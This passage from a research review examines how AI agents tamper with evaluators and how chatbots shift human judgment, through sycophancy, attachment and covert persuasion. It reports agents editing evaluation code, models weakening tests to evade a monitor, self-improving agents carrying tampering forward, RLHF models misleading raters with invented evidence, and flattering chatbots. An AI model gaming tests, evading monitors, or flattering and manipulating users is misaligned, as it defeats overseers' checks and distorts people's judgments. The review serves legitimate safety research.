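The 50% rate for both models is hard to interpret. Each model ran equally often in two agent designs, so the rate could mean that agents with one design always edited the evaluator and agents with the other never did. Any edit to the main evaluation file, even a harmless one, also counted as an attempt. But at least some episodes involved real tampering, because reported scores rose well above the true ones when the agents could edit the evaluator.

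### Punishing only the tampering that a monitor can see

Developers can't block a model's access to a test that the model has to supply. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a number puzzle in which the model Qwen3-8B returned both its solution and the test for checking it. The model could cheat by replacing or weakening the test, or by substituting an easier puzzle so that the test checked the wrong problem.

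With no safeguard, the model learned to replace the test in most of its attempts. Ward and colleagues then added a monitor that caught every replaced test but no other kind of cheating, and penalised the model for each one. The model stopped replacing the test and instead learned to weaken it in about 26% of attempts. A developer who trusted the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest. Williams and colleagues' chatbot adapted similarly when a second judge vetoed its lies about bookings.

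Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor to control which neurons flagged attempts update, rather than to change the reward. They add two sets of extra neurons to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only one set, which the developers delete after training. Deleting it cut cheating of all kinds to nearly zero, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect. The model's success rate on a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible ended about 16 percentage points above its starting level.

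This result is promising because the model gains nothing by fooling the monitor. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The monitor caught every instance of the one kind of cheating it looked for, and the model already cheated 4.7% of the time after initial training, before reinforcement learning began, so it had examples to learn from.

### Agents that keep their changes

In the experiments above, an altered test affects only one attempt or episode, but a self-improving agent can carry the alteration into later versions of itself. Such an agent repeatedly rewrites its harness (the code around a language model), tries the new version on some tasks, and keeps versions according to their results. The harness may include the code that computes, stores and compares scores.

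In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to examine published records from four such systems. They added a fifth, ScientistOne, which conducts automated research and edits its own workspace but doesn't evolve its harness. The table gives the results. A "finding" is a change that Luna identified as tampering.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Average carried by the final best agents |
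|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Couldn't be traced |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some changes from the first ten iterations survived through runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

These rates overstate how often agents changed their judges, because the study's definition of tampering also covers acts such as going beyond authorised access or attributing a result to the wrong source, whether or not they raised a score. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings, about 250, concerned the evaluation code. In DGM, 30% concerned records. Altering records can also change the judge if they hold the scores used to choose between versions.

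Luna's errors make the breakdown even rougher. Wang and colleagues tested Luna by inserting known cases of tampering, and harmless edits designed to resemble them, into real code changes. Luna found 75% of the tampering but identified the right part of the harness for only 40% of it. It also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If an iteration contained ten such edits and the errors were independent, Luna would have about a 48% chance of flagging at least one. Ordinary edits probably trigger fewer false alarms because they look less like tampering.

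Findings survived in the best agents, so selecting for high scores doesn't reliably remove tampering. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on those scores to decide what counts as an improvement. The surviving findings don't prove that selection favoured tampering, because at HyperAgents' average rate, any agent would accumulate about 5.2 findings after five or six changes if nobody removed them.

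### What the system cards count

AI companies have tested much stronger models, but their figures often don't separate exploiting a grader from changing one. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a company's report on its tests of a model), gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on coding problems with no honest solution. The model cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when prompted not to. Both rates were lower than for any earlier model tested. They don't show how often the model changed the tests, though the summary lists deleting failing tests instead of fixing them as an example of overeager behaviour.

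Other figures concern models' awareness of the grader. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog and so a weak source, the June card for Claude Fable 5 covers training in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking. About 24% of episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% were actively exploitative. OpenAI has also reported that several leading models, at some points in training, reasoned about what the grader would reward without special prompting. Such awareness may make it easier for a model to exploit or alter the grader, but it is not itself tampering.

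Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that some training environments for computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments outside the model's training. Anthropic audited all the computer-use environments and removed the affected ones from future runs. Guessing a password breaches security but doesn't change the grader's standard, so this case is exploitation rather than tampering.

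Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, raised the worry that cheating on training tasks could lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Wu and Tang cite it among evidence that simple score gaming can develop into broader misalignment. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a different training run in which researchers repeated some of the study's tests and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful reward hacking was very rare in that run, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a model learns to hack often.

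Developers had not solved the problem by late 2026. Anthropic wrote in September that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from the same month, says the company had paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning. Removing a faulty environment prevents further training on the fault, but developers can do this only after someone has noticed it.

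### Judges that are language models

If the grader is a language model, its verdicts can change even if nobody alters its code. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found in 18,240 judgments that AI judges generally became more lenient, by up to 9.8 percentage points, when a prompt described the consequences of their verdicts for the judged model, such as retraining, shutdown or public release. The experimenters supplied that information, but an agent that can write to its grader could in principle supply it too. The experiment doesn't test whether training would teach an agent to do so.

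## Randomised trials of how AI changes people's judgments

The best evidence on how easily AI changes people's judgments comes from trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots. Tests on AI graders and simulated users can't show this.

Few of these trials were designed to distinguish a mistaken verdict from a changed standard, so how well their results do so depends largely on what people rated and when.

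### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of mistaken verdicts. People checked the work of two small models before and after ordinary RLHF. For LLaMA-2-7B, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. They also saw the model's choice and its argument for it. For Deepseek-Coder-7B, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

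| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

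The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests raters tended to write. This is unsurprising, because Wen and colleagues had seen raters write only two or three such tests in a pilot and designed the reward to match.

The raters' standards didn't change. They didn't know which model had produced an output, and each of them saw a question only once. The model exploited raters who were short of time, whereas the correct labels for the passages came from readers with no time limit. Both models are now very old, and the study had few raters, but it showed that RLHF could teach a model to mislead real people without anyone designing the reward to encourage it.

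### Experts who see the machine's verdict first

Raters can also go wrong because of what they see just before they judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges that grade medical notes written by other AI systems. Hospitals can't review every note by hand, so they check the AI judge against a sample of clinicians' ratings. Abou Mrad and colleagues want those clinicians to rate each note without seeing the AI's verdict, because otherwise their agreement with the AI judge may only show that it influenced them.

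The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy otherwise | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
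|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists lost less accuracy, but even the most experienced group lost nearly half of its accuracy. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, and their error rate was chosen to suit the experiment rather than to match hospital use, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work.

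In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, readers gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by only 4.8 points (9.6 among students). The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the mammograms, but recording an opinion first probably gives some protection against wrong feedback.

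Both experiments measured how people judged the image in front of them. A radiologist who followed a bad suggestion may read the next mammogram as well as ever without the AI. However, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which working with a biased AI system altered the processes behind people's own judgments and made their biases stronger, often without their noticing. The effect was larger than when people interacted with one another, partly because AI systems amplify the biases they pick up and partly because of how people perceive AI.

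An agent that shows its rater a confident assessment of its own work could therefore raise its ratings without flattery or argument. That assessment is easy to hide from paid raters but much harder to hide from ordinary users, because the agent's confidence is part of the reply they have to judge.

### One flattering conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how one flattering reply or conversation changes people's judgment of their own behaviour. Its three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or condemned what the poster had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over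 eight rounds. The table shows how much approval changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People's views of their own quarrels changed about half as much as their views of imaginary ones. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on how right they felt.

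People also rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted their source 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. A company that trains its models on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the flattery.

The lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison is a large weakness of these results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with two of the three experiments, reports that the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The live-chat participants had deliberately recalled ambiguous conflicts, so some presumably faced unfair criticism. Part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot lowering people's confidence rather than the flattering one raising it. Unsurprisingly, people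 also rated the critical chatbot lower.

It is also uncertain whether the flattery changed a standard. People who now feel sure they are right will presumably give a lower rating to the next adviser who disagrees with them. But Cheng and colleagues took all their measurements right after one interaction, and no participant rated a second adviser.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbots: an ordinary one, an objective one, and two with different degrees of sycophancy. The objective chatbot scored 3.66 for respect, while the most sycophantic scored 4.47. But the ordinary chatbot had the highest average satisfaction and trust, at 4.41 and 4.26, against 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective one. Making a chatbot more flattering than the ordinary one apparently added little to its ratings. People exchanged about the same number of messages with all four, so a developer who rewarded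 conversation length would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

### Three weeks of flattery

The best evidence that flattery changes people's standards comes from how they rated their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. The longest study assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All the chatbots used GPT-4o and had no memory of earlier conversations. For the neutral version, a second call to the model removed any approving language from its replies.

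By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They had not spent less time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

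The chatbot hadn't produced the friends' behaviour, and random assignment should have given both groups equally good friends on average, so the lower scores look like the result of a higher standard. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from AI can "raise the bar" for human relationships. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap, rather than how understood people felt by the chatbot alone, statistically accounted for part of the fall in satisfaction.

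Another possible explanation is that people who followed the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others, behaved worse towards their friends and so had less pleasant conversations. The advice would then have changed the conversations people were judging rather than how they judged them. A further experiment with 1,099 people found that one sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, but the experiment didn't track their behaviour over three weeks. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, and the effect on it was small.

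In a single-conversation study with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. These findings fit the idea of a raised standard, because nobody had yet had that conversation. But they are therefore expectations rather than experiences, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't check how long they lasted.

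If the standard did change, the chatbot benefited without getting a higher score, because the people it competes with got lower ones. A developer who looked only at the chatbot's own ratings would miss this.

Letting people choose their chatbot didn't protect them either. In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another style to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

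### Liking less and wanting more

Flattery and warmth can also lose their appeal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to one of five settings, which ranged from cold and formal to one where it joked, described feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered previous conversations.

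After each session, people rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the gap would have closed shortly after the thirtieth session, but the trial ended before then.

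This is close to the test of scoring the same outputs twice. The underlying model didn't change, people kept scoring it, and random assignment provided the comparison, though conversations varied from day to day. Half the participants also had a chatbot with a growing memory, but memory made no noticeable difference to these ratings. Repeated exposure apparently made people harsher judges of warmth. Their ratings of helpfulness stayed stable, and they never rated the warm versions as clearly more helpful.

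Over the same four weeks, people became more attached to the chatbot. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two normally go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person falls into this group for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

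The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for declining enjoyment. People were asked whether they felt sad that their conversations were finished, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Agreement in that week means something different from agreement earlier, when more conversations were to come. The same question was used to measure wanting when identifying the 23%, so some of them may have been sad about losing the chatbot rather than becoming dependent on it.

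But other measures support the finding. At the end of the month, people who had talked to warm chatbots said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. In a separate trial, 1,506 people used the chatbot only once, and the warm versions had no clear effect on this intention a month later. People who used the chatbot repeatedly were also about twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to it at the end as people who used it once. People weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are less reliable than comparisons within them.

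These results are mixed for an agent that might change its judge. People's growing resistance to warmth works against an agent that relies on charm for high ratings. Unlike Bob, who became easier to please as he saw more conspiracy content, these users became harder to please. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, the usual basis for training, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run. Attachment works in the agent's favour, however, because someone who wants to keep talking may return despite enjoying it less. The behaviour a chatbot learns would therefore depend on what the developer rewards.

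| Possible reward | Lead of warm versions over cold ones, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Engagement in the first session | 11 |
| Engagement averaged over the month | 7.4 |
| Engagement in the twentieth session | 4 |
| Helpfulness averaged over the month | 0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 |

Using a month of ratings instead of single ratings would weaken the incentive to be warm but not remove it. Rewarding return visits could preserve that incentive even after people stopped enjoying the conversations. A moderate warmth setting was the most effective, since people disliked the warmest version. By Kirk and colleagues' measure, a typical chatbot released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unadjusted setting to that moderate one.

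People who talked with warm chatbots also agreed more strongly, by 4.9 points, that AI systems in general really are conscious or have feelings, though most still didn't believe it. A single session had no clear effect on this belief a month later. Four weeks with a warm chatbot did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

Warmth alone may not have caused any of these effects, because the settings that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic on standard tests.

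### Five days of personal advice

There is only weak evidence so far for the plausible idea that a chatbot can influence users more when it has information about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot had a memory of previous conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and the third had neither.

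All three groups changed in similar ways. With each session, people's feeling of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points. They also became more willing to follow its advice, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. People seem to have become more generous towards the chatbot overall without changing their opinion of its individual replies, which suggests that developers should ask users about both.

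Personalisation mostly made no difference to these trends. At first, it made people less inclined to take the advice, perhaps because they found it presumptuous for a chatbot to know a lot about them on the first day.

After the five days, people considered it more acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from chatbots, and to tell them intimate things. Acceptance of telling them intimate things rose most, by 0.74 points. These are changes in the standards that people apply to others as well as themselves. In two of the three groups, the one with memory and the one with no personal information, people also became less comfortable asking other people for advice.

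These before-and-after changes are weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups, because every group used a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues can't tell how much people would have changed if they had spent five days thinking about their relationships without a chatbot, or had only answered the same questions twice.

The direction of change also differs between the trials. People came to feel closer to the chatbot over five days in Akbulut and colleagues' trial, and better understood by it over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but they came to feel less understood over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The trials used different chatbots, topics and questions, any of which could explain the difference. It is too early to conclude that exposure generally makes people more lenient, or less.

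### Covert and open persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A more careful operator could insert political claims less noticeably. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

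Researchers built a full chatbot service, with web search and voice, and paid people to use it for four weeks so that they would get used to it. They then randomly assigned these people to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

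| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that it was building up.

One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to make its argument. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to jobs, money and AI, so they expected it to come up easily and thought nearly everyone would hear the argument at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The team then added an economics story and suggested topics of conversation to everyone's daily news digest, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Most other political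 subjects would offer fewer chances. Abortion, for example, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

The covert effect was smaller than the open one partly because not everyone in the covert group heard the intended argument. Being in that group raised the chance of hearing it by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. If everyone had heard it, the covert effect would have roughly doubled, but it would still have been only a fifth of the open effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered few, but their views didn't shift further.

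The other reason is that a passing remark is weak persuasion. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one. The models could persuade people, since in a separate experiment a single open conversation shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

The covert effect also seems to fade. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the shift was about 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for those who had one within a week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so this is only suggestive. The effect of a conversation devoted to one subject can last longer. In a side experiment, the team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise improved opinions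 by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The team measured opinions on basic income only immediately after the open conversation, so that result is weaker evidence of a lasting change of mind.

Users noticed the covert arguments to some extent. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to continue with it or recommend it. Neither their trust in it nor their use of it during the trial fell measurably.

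A determined company could persuade people more effectively than the chatbot in this trial did. The chatbot followed a deliberately restrained instruction and had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material. But the subject was an easy one on which to persuade people, and the payments and suggested topics probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

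### Influence as a side effect

An agent that shifts opinions only as a by-product of earning good ratings hasn't been told to look for chances to persuade, so on subjects that seldom come up it would probably shift opinions even less than the covert chatbot did. It might also push different users in different directions, unless something in its training favoured one direction.

Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, or 80 over the trial, and basic income came up in only two or three of them on average. An agent has far more chances to change the standards by which people judge its own work. Each time it writes a summary for a busy manager, it has a chance to change what the manager expects from a summary, without having to raise the subject.

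It's less clear that many small influences add up. Oberman's advisor gains from cultivating reliance because each message has a permanent effect. If the effect in Oberman's worked example faded by 5% a round, the advisor would lose more by sending the message than it gained, however long the session lasted. Persuasion by passing remarks may well fade faster than that.

Some of the other changes came quickly and then levelled off. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and stayed about the same size. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sense of the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool settled after the first week. The levelling off makes slow, unlimited drift less of a worry, but the speed means that an agent wouldn't have to plan far ahead to benefit from a change that takes a week.

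In all these trials, the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour in advance. The trials therefore show how far a given behaviour moves people, but not which behaviour a chatbot would learn from people's reactions. One clue comes from Velez and colleagues, who gave the opening messages of the covert conversations to a chatbot with the open persuasion instructions and had a reward model score both sets of replies. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would discourage open argument, which changed people's political views the most. It would be less likely to discourage flattery, which people rated highly even as it changed their view of their own conduct.

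## Evidence from systems in public use

Companies train chatbots partly on how the public reacts to them. Records of public use can therefore show both how chatbots change people's standards and how people's reactions change chatbots, while trials with preset chatbots leave out the second effect. But these users weren't randomly assigned to their chatbots, so causes are hard to establish.

### What Claude's users approve of

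Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.) To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the transcripts. They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to do three things:

- distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion
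- replace the user's moral judgments with the chatbot's
- take over decisions that depend on the user's values, for example by scripting a break-up message word for word

The team mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. This is a lenient test because there are only four levels, and a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

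Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The other two severe forms were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds drew a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users showed signs of having acted, or made moral judgments, against their own values drew a share well below average.

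The high ratings are a problem for using ordinary users as judges, because people who have come to believe something false don't know that it's false and so have no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating. Most of the users in this group kept their false beliefs, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. They resemble Bob, since somebody who now believes in a plot against them will probably prefer a chatbot that confirms it to one that doubts it. However, the chatbot most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, so many of them may have had that preference from the start.

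The low ratings look more encouraging because they suggest that users mark down a chatbot that leads them to betray their values, but this result is partly circular. The team identified many of these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly. A user who felt fine about sending a message they would once have found shameful wouldn't count as a case. The ratings therefore show that users mark down harm they notice, but not how often they notice it. In the main sample, the team found no case in which a user's moral judgments had demonstrably changed against their values. This is also hard to interpret, because a user whose values had really changed would see no reason to complain.

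Observational data also can't show that the risky behaviour caused the high ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less agreeable reply. People who ask for help with a relationship may be more grateful than people with a software bug. The pattern was similar in every subject area, which counts against that explanation, but people asking about the same subject also differ.

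The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the release alone doesn't seem to explain it. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, which would be a change in the people judging it. Alternatively, the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, since better models make fewer basic mistakes for people to complain about. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they analysed each conversation on its own instead of following users over time.

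The researchers also tested whether a reward model would pass users' preferences on to the chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgment, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best. Picking from more replies did not change the rate of this behaviour much, so this reward model neither copied users' apparent preference for the behaviour nor corrected it.

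### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update gave more weight to users' approval, which led the model to flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but did not report how much each change contributed.

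OpenAI's standard tests before release found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, so it had to choose between the experts' impressions and the users' approval. It went with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

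By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was mainly a case of exploiting a judge. Training had led the model to give replies that users rated too highly, much as it did with Williams and colleagues' simulated users, and the update was public too briefly to change anyone's standards much. The people who supplied the ratings may have been using ChatGPT for years, which could already have changed what they liked, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence either way.

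The live trial failed because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which depend on much the same user judgments as the new reward. A model that has learned to please users will usually do well on these measures. Krueger and colleagues had warned that choosing between versions in this way can reward behaviour that training alone would not.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, as some tired of warmth in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, but not if the chatbot has changed what satisfies them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI also promised to test specifically for sycophancy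 and to let personality problems block a release even when users like the new version. These promises are more useful because they bring in judges other than the users whose approval the model has learned to win.

### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

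If attachment to GPT-4o had changed its users' standards, they would have rated the same GPT-5 reply lower than if they had never used GPT-4o. Another possible explanation is that their standards hadn't changed and GPT-5 was worse at some things they valued.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is good evidence that at least one person's standard changed, because nobody could have judged a chatbot by whether it was Rui before GPT-4o existed. No improvement in GPT-5's replies would have met that standard.

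Other people tried to get their companion back by changing the new model. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people with AI companions, interviewed 13 and analysed about 41,900 posts and comments from a Reddit forum. Participants found changes by the AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Some wrote instructions to restore the companion's old behaviour, or moved it to another company's chatbot, evidently using the old character as the benchmark for the new one.

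But posts by committed protesters are weak evidence of how common this was. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026, which came from only 6,270 accounts. The table shows the reasons in the 22,879 posts that gave one. A post could count towards two reasons. The last column is an interpretation and not part of Wu's study.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts | Which explanation it fits |
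|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | Mostly attachment |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% | Either |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Neither |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Either |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% | Neither |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Either |

Many people also objected to losing the choice. People can object to this without being attached to a product or thinking it has become worse. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship.

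Less selective records give more support to the rival explanation. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined a large Reddit forum in the week after GPT-5's release and found 1,332 posts complaining about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Only about 30% involved emotional uses such as therapy or companionship. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after many model releases. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. People complained about losing a companion, but also about broken writing and coding routines. The share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points when Anthropic released Claude 4, so people don't automatically resent a successor.

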